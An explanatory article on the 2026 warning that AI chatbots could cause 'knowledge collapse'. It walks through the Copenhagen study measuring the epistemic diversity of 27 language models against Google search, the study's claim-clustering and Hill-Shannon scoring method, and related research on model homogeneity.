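# Could AI chatbots cause a global knowledge collapse? The feedback-loop warning of autumn 2026 and the research behind it

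## The October 2026 warning and the loop it describes

Knowledge collapse is a gradual narrowing of the knowledge that people can reach or use. AI researchers apply the term to a possible effect of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. If most people get their information from a few such services, and those services give everyone much the same information, other facts and views could slowly fall out of use. The idea reached a wide public in autumn 2026, first through a University of Copenhagen press release dated 26 September, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), and then through Christian Cawley's 2 October report on the technology site TechRadar, *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity* (2026). In the rest of the headline, TechRadar warned that a "vicious cycle" could cause "global knowledge collapse".

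Both are based on *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025). Its first author, Dustin Wright, was a postdoctoral researcher at Copenhagen and is now at Aalborg University, and its senior author, Isabelle Augenstein, is a professor of computer science at Copenhagen. The researchers prompted 27 large language models, the systems that produce chatbots' answers, on 155 topics in 200 wordings each, and broke the replies into about 70 million separate claims. Every model's claims were less varied than those in pages from a Google search. Even the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, fell short by at least 18.7 percent, according to the university.

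In the release, Wright said that chatbots largely show users "the same information over and over again", and so affect both how people look for knowledge and "which knowledge we have access to".

### What Augenstein warned of

The vicious cycle is Augenstein's idea. According to 24 Канал's *ШІ може призвести до глобального колапсу знань, зменшуючи їхню різноманітність* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechRadar's article, Augenstein fears that the most popular content will become more dominant while people increasingly ignore everything else. When a chatbot's answer includes a view because it is widely held, more people read and repeat that view, while views left out of the answer lose potential readers. Augenstein compared this to globalisation, which is convenient but reduces variety by putting the same products and coffee shops everywhere.

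Similar worries predate chatbots. Wright and colleagues mention two about recommender systems, the software that picks what a feed or shop shows next. One is popularity bias, where popular items gain exposure because they are popular. The other is filter bubbles, where people mostly see more of what they already like.

Augenstein's second concern is that models will begin to learn from their own output, which is already less varied than what humans write. The Danish news agency Ritzau reported this concern on the day of the release, in a story B.T. published as *Ensidig brug af chatbots kan resultere i videnskollaps* (2026; roughly, "One-sided use of chatbots can result in knowledge collapse").

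These two mechanisms depend on different things going wrong. The popularity cycle works through what people read and repeat, so it could run with a single model that nobody retrains. Models can learn from their own output only if chatbot text gets into the training data for later models, which could happen even if most users still read widely.

According to B.T., Augenstein has no objection to using AI for a quick overview of a topic but recommends going to the sources for anything deeper. One reason is that a Google search automatically shows its sources, including the less prominent ones, whereas a chatbot presents a finished answer and the user has to think to ask where it came from. This contrast is weaker for chatbots that search the web and link to their sources, though a reader still has to open the links.

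The researchers also did not say that a collapse had begun. According to *Idiocracy a valóságban?*, a Hungarian report on PCWPlus.hu, Augenstein thinks that no global collapse has taken place and that newer models give somewhat more varied answers than older ones. Wright and colleagues found that variety had risen substantially over three years and offered this as a counter to pessimism.

Coverage of the study varied widely. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026), published four days before TechRadar's report, described a gap that had been shrinking for years, "not a sudden collapse", and mentioned that EMNLP, a major peer-reviewed conference on language technology, had accepted the paper. The Polish site Telepolis.pl, in *Google lepsze od chatbotów AI. Naukowcy nie mogą się nadziwić*, said that nothing suggested the gap would suddenly close. Some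 details also changed between reports. Both 24 Канал and PCWPlus.hu give GPT-5's shortfall as 18.5 percent and refer to 70 million answers, but the study collected 1.7 million answers, which contained 70 million claims. PCWPlus.hu credits the Indian broadcaster NDTV and 24 Канал credits TechRadar, so the error probably originated in the English-language reports.

### How a model answers, and why rare statements drop out

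A large language model is trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given a question, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a large set of numbers adjusted during training to make the predictions fit the training text as well as possible. The model does not go through a list of the known views on a subject and choose which ones to mention.

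The parameters cannot hold all of that text word for word, so training is a kind of compression. ScholarPeer attributes the narrowness of the answers to this compression, and the researchers give the same reason in B.T. A statement that appears in thousands of documents, in many wordings, leaves a strong trace in the parameters, while one that appears in three documents leaves a faint trace or none.

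The model then picks which views to include in its answer. The Decoder reports an example from Andrew Peterson in which someone asks what causes inflation and the model answers "monetary policy". This leaves out what other schools of economists would have answered, though the model has not made anything up. The Copenhagen team adopts Peterson's definition of knowledge collapse as an increasingly narrow set of views standing between people and the full range of human knowledge.

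Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Say that 60 percent of the training text on inflation blames monetary policy, 32 percent blames shortages of goods, and a handful of rarer explanations share the remaining 8 percent. A model that always continues with the likeliest option will name monetary policy every time, so 60 percent of the text has become 100 percent of the answers. In practice the software usually picks with some randomness, which lets the shortages through as well. But a common setting, top-p sampling, also trims the tail: the software ranks the candidates, keeps the likeliest until their probabilities add up to a threshold, and discards the rest. Wright and colleagues used a threshold of 0.9. In the inflation example the two leading explanations already add up to 0.92, and the rarer ones never appear, however often anyone asks. (A real model chooses token by token,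 and a long answer can list several causes, so the numbers give the direction of the effect and say nothing about its size.)

Compression can hardly be the full explanation, though. Larger models have more room for rare material, yet Wright and colleagues found that they tended to give less varied answers than smaller ones.

All this describes a model that answers from its parameters alone. Early consumer chatbots mostly worked this way and were often out of date as a result, according to Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026). Companies then added web search. The general technique, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), gives the model passages found by a search so that it can answer from them as well as from its training. Wright and colleagues built a simple version. They took the top 20 search results for each topic, split the pages into paragraphs, selected the paragraphs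 closest in meaning to the prompt, and gave the model up to 1,000 tokens of them along with the question.

RAG helps with rare statements because a model can repeat a fact from the passage it has just received, even if that fact is too weakly stored in its parameters to recall unaided. Wright and colleagues found that RAG made answers more varied overall, but topics about the United States gained more than topics about some other countries because search results for the US topics were more varied to begin with. RAG can only pass on what the search finds, and the model still condenses the passages into one answer, with the same tendencies in prediction as before.

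InternetUA's *Дослідники з’ясували, як нейромережі можуть звужувати кругозір користувачів* (2026) fairly objects that search engines also determine what people see first, because they rank pages. iXBT Live's *«Коллапс знаний»* (2026) opens by observing that people who use a search engine now often get a ready-made text written by AI, and Wright and colleagues call their finding particularly alarming for that reason. The plain lists of links that they compared with chatbots were more varied, but such lists are becoming less common and users may not see them for much longer.

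### The links of the loop

A feedback loop is a process whose output becomes its later input. Put together, Augenstein's two concerns describe a loop with four links:

1. Chatbots give narrower answers than the sources people would otherwise consult.
2. People rely on those answers in place of the other sources.
3. People then learn less and publish less, or they publish things that resemble one another.
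4. Later models search the resulting web and train on it, and their answers become narrower still.

Any of these can be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence. How strongly each one holds also matters. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each trip round the loop removes a tenth of the variety in circulation. After ten trips, about 35 percent is left. If only a fifth of what people write has passed through a chatbot, so that each trip removes 2 percent, ten trips leave about 82 percent. If people also keep adding new observations and opinions, variety may not fall at all. Much of the disagreement about knowledge collapse is about which of these three cases is closest to the truth.

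The Copenhagen study measured one link in the loop, the narrowness of answers. If variety keeps rising from one generation of models to the next, as it did over the three years the study covers, this link could weaken even if no one addresses the others. Answers could also stay as narrow as they are and do little harm, if people get enough of their knowledge elsewhere.

The University of Copenhagen release begins with everyday uses of chatbots: deciding what to make for dinner, wording a difficult email to the boss, and finding out what it means when interest rates rise. Only the last has much to do with public knowledge, so heavy use of chatbots for the other two would tell us little about the loop. Whether chatbots narrow what people see depends on what those people would otherwise have read. Someone who asks a chatbot instead of reading four articles on interest rates has probably seen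 less, but someone who would otherwise have read nothing has seen more, even if everybody gets the same answer.

Reading chatbot answers can affect what people learn and publish in several ways. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) summarises a theoretical model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar in which good AI advice helps each person now but makes it less worthwhile to learn things oneself, which erodes the community's knowledge in the long run. People may also publish less. After the release of ChatGPT, users posted fewer questions and answers on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help one another. In INET Oxford's *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing*, the researcher Del Rio-Chanona warns that future models may not have enough public data to train on. That warning concerns how much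 people write, which can rise or fall independently of how similar their writing is.

Chatbot text returns to the models by two routes. The slower route is training, in which each new model learns from text collected up to some date. If much of that text came from earlier models, rare content and quality can suffer, which researchers call model collapse. Developers have some control here because they choose what to train on. The faster route is search, which doesn't require a new model, because a chatbot can retrieve a page as soon as a search engine has indexed it. Axios reports an argument by Graphite, a company that advises businesses on their visibility in AI search, that chatbots' search tools can degrade when they retrieve AI-generated pages derived from earlier AI answers. RAG may therefore both weaken and strengthen the loop, since it brings in rare material that the model's parameters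 have lost but is also the quickest way for one chatbot's answer to end up in another's.

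## How the Copenhagen study measures the variety of chatbot answers

Wright and colleagues count claims, meaning self-contained statements about the world, and call the variety of claims in a set of texts epistemic diversity. Counting different words or sentences would be misleading, because two chatbot answers can mean the same thing with hardly a word in common, or contradict each other when they differ only by a "not".

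The paper's title and main finding have changed since it first came out in October 2025. The original version, *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), reported that nearly all the models were less diverse than a basic web search. The current version reports that all of them were. The numbers of models, topics and prompts stayed the same, but an earlier version describes 20 web pages per topic and the current one describes 40.

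### The models, topics and prompts

The 27 models come from four families. Anyone can download the models from three of the families, but OpenAI's models run only on the company's own systems.

| Family | Developer | Models | Size (parameters) | Release dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba | 9 | 7 to 72 billion | February 2024 to April 2025 |
| Gemma | Google | 8 | 1 to 27 billion | February 2024 to March 2025 |
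| Llama | Meta | 7 | 3 to 70 billion | July 2023 to December 2024 |
| GPT | OpenAI | 3 | undisclosed | November 2022 to August 2025 |

Each family covers several generations, and the downloadable ones also come in several sizes, so the researchers could compare newer models with older ones and larger models with smaller ones. The newest model, GPT-5, was more than a year old when the press release came out. The study does not include Claude or Gemini, though the University of Copenhagen mentions both when it explains what a chatbot is.

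Of the 155 topics, 32 are general subjects such as democracy, prisons, plastic waste and same-sex marriage. The other 123 belong to 12 countries, with nine to eleven topics each. Most of these are people, such as the footballer Diego Maradona and the poet Du Fu, or events, such as the Soweto uprising and the Tigray War. The researchers chose some topics at random and some by hand. They looked for subjects whose English Wikipedia article was rated at least C on Wikipedia's quality scale. As they acknowledge, this leaves out very obscure subjects, where a model's knowledge is probably thinnest.

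The researchers also say that every event on the list happened before any of the models' training data ends. At least one topic appears to be an exception. The Wagner Group's rebellion in Russia was in June 2023, seven months after the release date that the study gives for GPT-3.5. One topic out of 155 can't change the averages much.

The prompts come from an earlier project on political slant, *IssueBench*, in which Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) started with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of real conversations with language models. They narrowed these to 408,000 English messages that might concern politics or writing, then to 32,100 that did touch on a political issue, then to 8,700 that asked for help with a piece of writing. Four graduate students replaced the issue in each message with a blank and removed anything that pushed the answer in one direction, but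 otherwise left the text alone. For example, a request for a positive "poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became a request for a "poeem" about the blank, with the misspelling kept. This produced 3,916 different templates. Wright and colleagues used 200 of them and say that computing costs kept them from using more.

In *Tracking Knowledge Diversity in LLM-Generated Responses*, a PyCon DE talk about the study, co-author Sarah Masud says the team avoided prompts that call for references, such as requests for a research article, because models might invent the citations. The team allowed requests for an explanation fit for a five-year-old. The sample templates in *llm_knowledge*, the software package the researchers released on PyPI with the study, include requests for a three-sentence review, a 700-word script for a book presentation, and a blog post of about 4,000 words.

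The university describes the prompts as based on questions from real users, but they are requests to write a text. Röttger and colleagues treat information-seeking as a separate use that their method could extend to. Asking a chatbot what a rise in interest rates means may produce a more or less varied set of claims than asking it for a blog post about interest rates, and the study has data only on the second kind of request.

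Each of the 27 models answered 200 prompts on each of 155 topics, once from its parameters alone and once with retrieved passages (RAG). That makes 27 × 155 × 200 × 2 = 1,674,000 answers, or about 1.7 million, the figure given in the paper. To score a model on a topic, the researchers pooled its 200 answers in one of the two settings, so the score reflects what many users would see between them. If a model gave every user the same ten views of capitalism, it would score badly despite the variety within each answer.

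### The web pages used for comparison

For the comparison with Google, the researchers searched for each of the 155 topics by name alone, with the location set to the United States, and took the top 40 results, for a total of 6,200 pages. The median page length was 2,132 tokens, and the researchers let each model write up to 2,100 tokens per answer so that a typical answer could be as long as a typical page.

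The average page is six times longer than the median, at 12,836 tokens, so a minority of very long pages must hold most of the text. Forty pages of average length contain about 513,000 tokens, compared with at most 420,000 in a model's 200 answers. Twenty pages would contain about 257,000. These totals are rough because the paper gives the same average and median for the 20-page and 40-page collections, and it is unlikely that both figures stayed the same when the amount of data doubled.

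Wright and colleagues call this a weak baseline. The models got 200 different requests on each topic, while Google got one, often a single word. Someone who really wanted to know about democracy would also search for its history, its critics or its condition in a particular country, and each search would bring up other pages. On the other hand, hardly anyone reads 40 pages on a topic. Like the 200 answers, the pages represent what many readers might find between them.

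The researchers also compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia, to see whether the claims matched what people write in the local language or in English. They used GPT-5 to split the English and local-language articles on each topic into claims, another program to find claims in the models' answers that might match, and GPT-5 again to determine which ones did. They left out the RAG answers because a model might have copied from a Wikipedia page that the search had returned.

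### Splitting the texts into claims

The next step turns each text into a list of claims. The software cuts the text into pieces of about three sentences, and a language model breaks each piece into separate claims. The model is instructed to stay faithful to the text, keep only claims about the topic, word each claim so that it makes sense on its own, and ignore sentences about the text itself.

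For example, a passage might read, "The East German government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and it divided the city for 28 years. This essay will explore its legacy." The model should return two claims, that the East German government built the Berlin Wall in 1961 and that the Berlin Wall divided Berlin for 28 years, and nothing from the last sentence. Across the study, this method produced about 70 million claims, or roughly 40 per answer.

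A model can make mistakes here too, so the researchers tried three versions of the instructions. Two people rated the accuracy of claims from 100 pieces of text on a five-point scale, and counted the claims the model had overlooked in another 100. Their accuracy ratings correlated at 0.74 (1 would be perfect agreement) and their counts at 0.58, so even for people it wasn't obvious how many claims a few sentences contain. A third person helped settle the disagreements. The researchers then had a language model imitate these judgements. On the examples people had rated, its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.6 for accuracy and 0.68 for overlooked claims. The researchers then used it to rate 6,000 cases across the three versions. They chose the instructions with three worked examples because they cared most about the accuracy of the claims.

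### Grouping claims that mean the same

Most of the 70 million claims repeat one another in slightly different words, so the researchers need to group claims with the same meaning. They call each group a meaning class.

A common way to compare sentences is with embeddings. A program turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences about similar things. A score called cosine similarity measures how close two lists are, with 1 as the maximum. Wright and colleagues show that sentences with different meanings can still score high, using an example about the American mathematician Claude Shannon. The sentence "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" has a similarity of 0.94 to the same sentence with a "not" added, and 0.805 to a version that replaces "information theory" with "quantum theory". A method that grouped sentences by similarity alone could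 easily put all three together, although the second contradicts the first and the third is about a different field.

The researchers therefore test for entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two claims go into the same class only if each entails the other. "Claude Shannon, an American mathematician, is the father of information theory" entails the same claim without "an American mathematician", but not vice versa, so the two go into separate classes. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is strict and ignores partial overlap.

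Earlier work on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, also measured variety across meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) measures how uncertain a model is about the meaning of its answer, since one idea can be worded in many ways, and treats high uncertainty as a sign that the model is making things up. The Copenhagen study counts a similar spread of meanings in the model's favour. Both can be right, because a question about someone's date of birth has one correct answer, while a request to write about democracy has thousands of correct things to mention. But the Copenhagen score does not check whether a claim is true. A model that called Shannon the father of quantum theory would gain a meaning class for this false claim. The researchers say that diversity should be weighed together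 with factuality and relevance.

The software groups the claims on a topic one at a time. For each new claim, it finds the six most similar earlier claims, using embeddings as a quick first filter. A smaller language model called DeBERTa, which Microsoft trained to recognise entailment, then checks each of the six pairs in both directions. If any pair passes, the new claim joins the class of the best match; otherwise, it starts a new class.

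The limit of six saves a great deal of computing. The researchers tested it on 50,000 claims from ten topics by checking each against the ten most similar claims, and found that 98.4 percent of the matches were among the six most similar. Even so, the full study took about 744 million entailment checks, close to 11 per claim. The researchers estimated that using GPT-5 for these would have cost about $44,640, so they accepted a somewhat less accurate model.

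A new claim needs to match only one existing member of a class, so a chain of small differences could put claims with different meanings in the same class. The software also re-examines any class with more than 100 claims and splits it where the claims form separate groups.

The researchers checked the finished classes for two kinds of error. To detect claims that had been wrongly combined, they had a language model rate small samples from the classes on a five-point scale, where 4 means that most of the sentences share at least one piece of information and 5 means that all of them do. The average was 4.17. To detect claims that had been wrongly separated, they had the model judge whether claims the software had left on their own belonged in a similar class. In 13.79 percent of cases, it judged that they did. People had labelled a few hundred examples beforehand to calibrate the model, but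 their ratings of how much the sentences in a class had in common had a correlation of only 0.44 before they discussed them.

For comparison, the researchers grouped the claims by embedding similarity alone. That method left out almost nothing that belonged in a class (0.4 percent), but the rating for how well the classes held together fell to 3.48. So the entailment method avoids false matches but misses some true ones. Each missed match can add a class that shouldn't exist, which makes a text look more varied than it is. This matters little if it affects all sources equally, but it could exaggerate the variety of the web pages more if hundreds of human authors word the same fact in more ways than one model does.

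Wright and colleagues also tried a measure that Liwei Jiang and colleagues had used, the average similarity between whole answers. The web pages were still more varied than the models' answers, but RAG and model size no longer made any difference, and most of the improvement over time disappeared. The researchers take this to mean that the cruder measure hides real differences. It could also mean that the findings about RAG, model size and improvement over time depend on how one measures variety. The gap between the models and the web pages appears with both measures, so it is the safer finding.

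### Turning the classes into a score

Once the claims are in classes, a useful score has to take into account how common each class is as well as how many there are, as Masud explains in her PyCon DE talk. Suppose that 90 of a model's 100 claims have the same meaning and the other ten each differ from all the rest. The count is 11 classes, yet a reader would meet the same claim about nine times out of ten.

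Entropy does this. Call the share of claims in a class p. The quantity ln(1/p), where ln is the natural logarithm, expresses how surprising it is to meet a claim from that class. It is zero if every claim belongs to the class and grows as the class gets rarer. Entropy, written H, is the average surprise over all the claims:

H = p₁ ln(1/p₁) + p₂ ln(1/p₂) + … + pₙ ln(1/pₙ)

If there are n classes and all are equally common, each share is 1/n, the surprise is always ln n, and so H = ln n. This gives a way to translate any entropy back into a number of classes. For an uneven mix with entropy H, we can ask how many equally common classes, D, would have the same entropy. The answer has to satisfy ln D = H, and therefore

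D = e^H

where e is about 2.718. This is the Hill-Shannon diversity, the score that Wright and colleagues report. Ecologists use it to compare the variety of species in different habitats.

With four equally common classes, H is ln 4, or about 1.386, and the score is exactly 4. If one class instead has 70 percent of the claims and the other three have 10 percent each, the surprise is ln(1/0.7), or about 0.357, for the common class and ln 10, or about 2.303, for each rare one. H is the weighted average, 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 2.303 ≈ 0.940, and the score is e^0.940, or about 2.56. The answers are then only about as varied as if they were spread evenly over two and a half classes.

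| Mix of claims | Classes | Entropy | Hill-Shannon diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four classes, equally common | 4 | 1.39 | 4.00 |
| Eight classes, equally common | 8 | 2.08 | 8.00 |
| Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 | 4 | 0.94 | 2.56 |
| One class with 90 claims, ten with one each | 11 | 0.56 | 1.74 |

In the first two rows, doubling the number of equally common classes doubles the Hill-Shannon score but raises entropy by only half, which is why the researchers did not report entropy itself. Percentages and multiples of the Hill-Shannon score are easy to interpret. Wright and colleagues can write that GPT-5's claims are more than five times as diverse as those of its predecessor GPT-4o, whereas a drop of 0.2 in the average similarity of the two models' answers would be hard to interpret.

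According to Masud, entropy also keeps random one-off claims from inflating the score. This is true when a few classes dominate, as in the last row of the table, but less so when most of a model's claims are one-offs. A hundred claims that all belong to different classes score 100, the highest possible, whether they are well-informed details or nonsense.

The score also changes little when very rare claims disappear, which is a drawback in a study of knowledge collapse. If an event has two main explanations, each with 49.5 percent of the claims, and ten minor ones with 0.1 percent each, the Hill-Shannon diversity is 2.15. Losing all ten minor explanations, five-sixths of the total, lowers the score by only 7 percent, to 2.00. A simple count of classes would fully reflect the loss, but it would also give a stray remark as much weight as the most common claim. Any single number has to balance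 rare claims against common ones, and Hill-Shannon diversity does so by weighting each class by how often it appears.

### Making samples of different sizes comparable

The models' answers and the web pages contain different numbers of claims, and a larger sample turns up more classes simply because it is larger. Drawing the same number of claims from each source corrects for this but hides some of the difference in variety. Suppose one source has 10 equally common classes and another has 1,000. A hundred random claims from each would almost certainly include all 10 classes in the first source and about 95 of those in the second, so the second would look less than ten times as varied when it is actually 100 times as varied.

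Wright and colleagues compare samples with the same coverage, a solution that Anne Chao and Lou Jost published in the journal *Ecology* in 2012. Coverage is the probability that the next claim from a source would fall into a class the sample already contains. In the example, samples with a coverage of one half would contain about 5 classes from the first source and about 500 from the second, which matches the true ratio of 100.

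Nobody knows a model's full repertoire, so coverage has to come from the sample itself. The clue lies in the classes that appear only once. Take 100 claims of which 20 are the only members of their class. Remove any one claim and ask whether the remaining 99 contain another from the same class. For 20 of the 100 the answer is no. That suggests that about 20 percent of new claims would fall into a class not seen before, and that coverage is about 80 percent. Chao and Jost's formula refines this slightly by also using the classes that appear exactly twice:

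C = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

Here n is the number of claims, f₁ the number of classes seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. With 100 claims, 20 classes seen once and 10 seen twice, the last fraction is 1,980/2,000, or 0.99. Coverage is then 1 − 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.802, or about 0.80, so the refinement hardly matters in a case like this.

The PyPI package has a separate function for each part of the procedure. It estimates the coverage of each sample, randomly discards claims from the other samples until their coverage matches the lowest (ecologists call this rarefaction), and then calculates the Hill-Shannon diversity.

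The researchers call the measured gap a lower bound because the software treats web pages slightly differently. It thins out the pages on a topic if their coverage exceeds the standard, as it does with everything else, but it can't add pages if coverage falls short. If the standard is 0.6 and the web sample reaches only 0.5, the models are scored on a larger part of their repertoire than the web is, and more pages would be expected to raise the web's score. This may also explain how search overtook the last few models between the two versions of the paper, since going from 20 pages to 40 would have brought thinly covered topics closer to the standard.

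Averaged over the topics, search scored 3,110 and GPT-5 scored 2,621, so search was at least 18.7 percent more diverse. The university's release describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7 percent less varied than Google, but GPT-5 scored only 15.7 percent lower. The "at least" refers only to the size of the web sample. If the grouping step does split human wording into too many classes, search's score is too high, and the coverage correction does not fix that.

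## What the Copenhagen study found and what it leaves untested

GPT-5 came within 16 percent of search, but most of the other models were far behind. A typical model answering from its parameters alone had a Hill-Shannon diversity of about 940, less than a third of search's 3,110. With retrieved passages (RAG), the typical score rose to about 1,596, just over half that of search.

| Source of the claims | Hill-Shannon diversity |
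|---|---|
| Google search, 40 pages | 3,110 |
| GPT-5 | 2,621 |
| Typical model with RAG | 1,596 |
| Typical model without RAG | 940 |
| Small models (up to 8 billion parameters), without RAG | 1,130 |
| Medium models, without RAG | 910 |
| Large models (27 billion or more), without RAG | 724 |

The finding that every model fell short of search depends on the number of web pages in the comparison. Against the earlier baseline of 20 pages, GPT-5 and the best models with RAG came close to search. The finding is therefore weak evidence about the very best models, though the conclusion about typical models is much safer.

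In the University of Copenhagen release, Wright said that every model was more uniform than Google "across all the topics we looked at". That goes slightly further than the paper, which reports scores averaged over those topics. A model can be more uniform than Google on average and still be less uniform on some topics.

### Newer models, smaller models and different countries

In three of the four families, newer models gave more varied answers than older ones. Alibaba's Qwen was the exception. The largest gains from one generation to the next came with Google's Gemma 3 in March 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5 accounted for most of OpenAI's improvement. Its claims were more than five times as varied as GPT-4o's, so GPT-4o cannot have scored much above 520, well below the typical model.

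That makes it hard to predict what the next generation will do. When the researchers compared whole answers by embedding similarity instead of counting claims, only GPT-5 and the first Gemma models departed from an otherwise flat trend. GPT-5's advance appears on both measures and is well supported, but the evidence for a steady rise across the industry is weaker.

More surprisingly, among the 24 models whose size is public, the small ones scored about 56 percent higher than the large ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise more of their training text, so different requests on a topic produce the same statements. If so, developers who make their models bigger to improve performance may also be making their output less varied.

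Errors could also explain part of the difference, because the score counts false claims too and small models may make more of them. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, give an idea of how large this effect can be. They repeatedly asked ten models to name a well-known person in a given profession, excluding names already given, and checked whether each name was valid. For a version of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, 71 percent of the names were invalid, including Aristotle as a woman philosopher. A plain count of different names would have included these errors.

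The same doubt applies to some of the results by country. When the models answered from their parameters, most countries' topics scored about the same, but those from Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil scored higher. The higher scores may come from more invented material, since it seems unlikely that the models' parameters hold more information about Ethiopian history than about French history.

RAG changed the order, and general topics and those from the United States, India, Russia, France and China gained most from it. Across the 13 groups of topics (12 countries and the general subjects), the gain from RAG correlated with the variety of the search results (0.73). The researchers think searching from the United States may have left out material on some countries. If they are right, a chatbot that searched from the country it was asked about, or in that country's language, might close some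 of the gap.

For five of the eight countries, the claims that matched English Wikipedia articles were significantly more varied than those that matched local-language articles. The reverse was true for no country. Topics about the United States were better represented than topics about any other country.

This finding is more directly relevant to knowledge collapse than the overall score. A low score may only mean that a model repeats the basics, but here the answers leave out a particular body of knowledge. However, the researchers asked everything in English, so the result shows what an English speaker learns about South Korea, for example, but not what a Korean learns by asking in Korean. Some of the gap could also come from article length, because longer articles contain more claims to match.

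### From pooled answers to what people know

Nobody in the study read the answers, and no model learned from another model's output. Wright and colleagues present knowledge collapse as a risk that follows from their findings, but that link depends on several steps they did not test.

The scores pool many answers and pages, so they describe what a large group of people sees. One person may well find more views in a chatbot's answer than on the first web page Google lists. The range of views narrows only across many people, if they all get the same answer when each would otherwise have read a different page.

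But people who use a search engine do not each read a different page either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all readers open the top result and the other half spread evenly over the remaining 39. The Hill-Shannon formula, applied to pages instead of claims, would count those 40 pages as only about 12 equally popular ones. Wright and colleagues gave a claim on the fortieth page the same weight as a claim on the first, so their baseline is closer to what people could find through Google than to what they do find. The chatbots' scores may also need to be lowered if real requests about a topic are less varied than the 200 templates. A fair comparison would weight each page and each request by how often people use it, which requires data on real users.

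The study also did not test accuracy. Web pages, like chatbot answers, contain mistakes and outdated figures, so we can't tell whether removing false claims would widen or narrow search's lead. The researchers note that they chose the topics for some countries as outsiders, and suggest that a later study could draw topics at random from what people ask chatbots. They used one of many versions of RAG, and they expect commercial products to behave differently.

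A collapse is a change over time, and the only change over time that the study measured was an improvement. This counts against a collapse but doesn't rule one out, because people may come to rely on chatbots faster than chatbots improve. If chatbots are 70 percent less varied than search, like the typical model without RAG, and people use them for a tenth of what they look up, the overall loss of variety is about 7 percent. If chatbots are only 16 percent less varied, like GPT-5, but people use them for half of what they look up, the loss is about 8 percent. The shares are invented and variety doesn't add up so neatly, but the example shows that the overall loss can grow even as chatbots' answers improve.

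### Whether different chatbots give the same answers

Wright and colleagues scored each model separately, so their figures do not show how much the 27 models' claims overlap. The overlap matters a great deal for the feedback loop, because the users of several chatbots could together know as much as the users of a search engine if each chatbot tends to produce different claims. If the chatbots tend to produce the same claims, switching between them won't help.

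Jiang, Chai and colleagues studied this overlap in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations and had each model answer each request 50 times. For every model and request, they used embeddings to calculate the average similarity between answers, which was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from two different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in advertising a set of phone cases, and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

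Jiang and colleagues also picked out the 50 most similar answers to each request. On average, these came from about eight different models. If each model had its own style and ideas, they would tend to come from a single model.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared it with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is only about 0.11. Any two texts on the same subject will score higher than that, whoever wrote them. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore searched the original answers from 43 models for pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs had a similarity above roughly 0.7, and between 20 and 32 percent were above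 0.8.

Part of the "hivemind" effect thus arises because the texts answer the same request. But the pairs of answers in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so the criticism explains only some of the effect. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* calls the unrelated answers "only a reference for the similarity scale".

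In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues reported that 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time formed two main groups, one around rivers and one around weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues, who had the answers from 43 models, used a language model to label what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90 percent and weaving in only 3 percent, so the answers were more concentrated on one idea than the original description suggested. When they tested 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, rivers appeared in 80.5 percent of answers. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried, so this example exaggerates how alike the models' answers usually are.

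People have compared time to a river since antiquity. Perhaps 80 percent of people would do so too if asked, but nobody knows, because neither team has human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource answers to three prompts, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

The Copenhagen study is stronger on this point because its search baseline lets it compare the models with something other than models. But the people who wrote the pages in that baseline were not responding to the 200 requests given to the models. A news article, an encyclopedia entry and a campaign group's home page differ partly because they have different purposes. Finding out how much of search's lead comes from this would require several hundred people to write about democracy from the same templates, without help from a chatbot.

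### Which ideas drop out

A single score for variety does not show what is missing. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) tried to identify what was missing on one subject, solutions to climate change. They were especially interested in post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions.

The researchers tested 29 models. Twenty-four came from eight families, with three models each: one without post-training, a post-trained one of similar size, and a larger post-trained one. Four were fast, cheap models from leading developers, including Claude Haiku and GPT-5 Nano. The last was ClimateGPT, a specialised model for climate questions. The researchers asked each model to describe, in one sentence, the best or most promising way to deal with climate change. They used 64 versions of this request,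 and each model answered every version 50 times. A language model extracted keywords from the resulting 92,800 answers, and the researchers sorted the keywords into 48 topics, partly by hand and partly with software.

Post-training made the answers less varied, and larger models gave a narrower range of answers than smaller ones, as in the Copenhagen study. Peter and colleagues measured only keywords relevant to the question, so nonsense from small models is a less likely explanation for the size effect they found. Their result makes the Copenhagen finding on size more credible.

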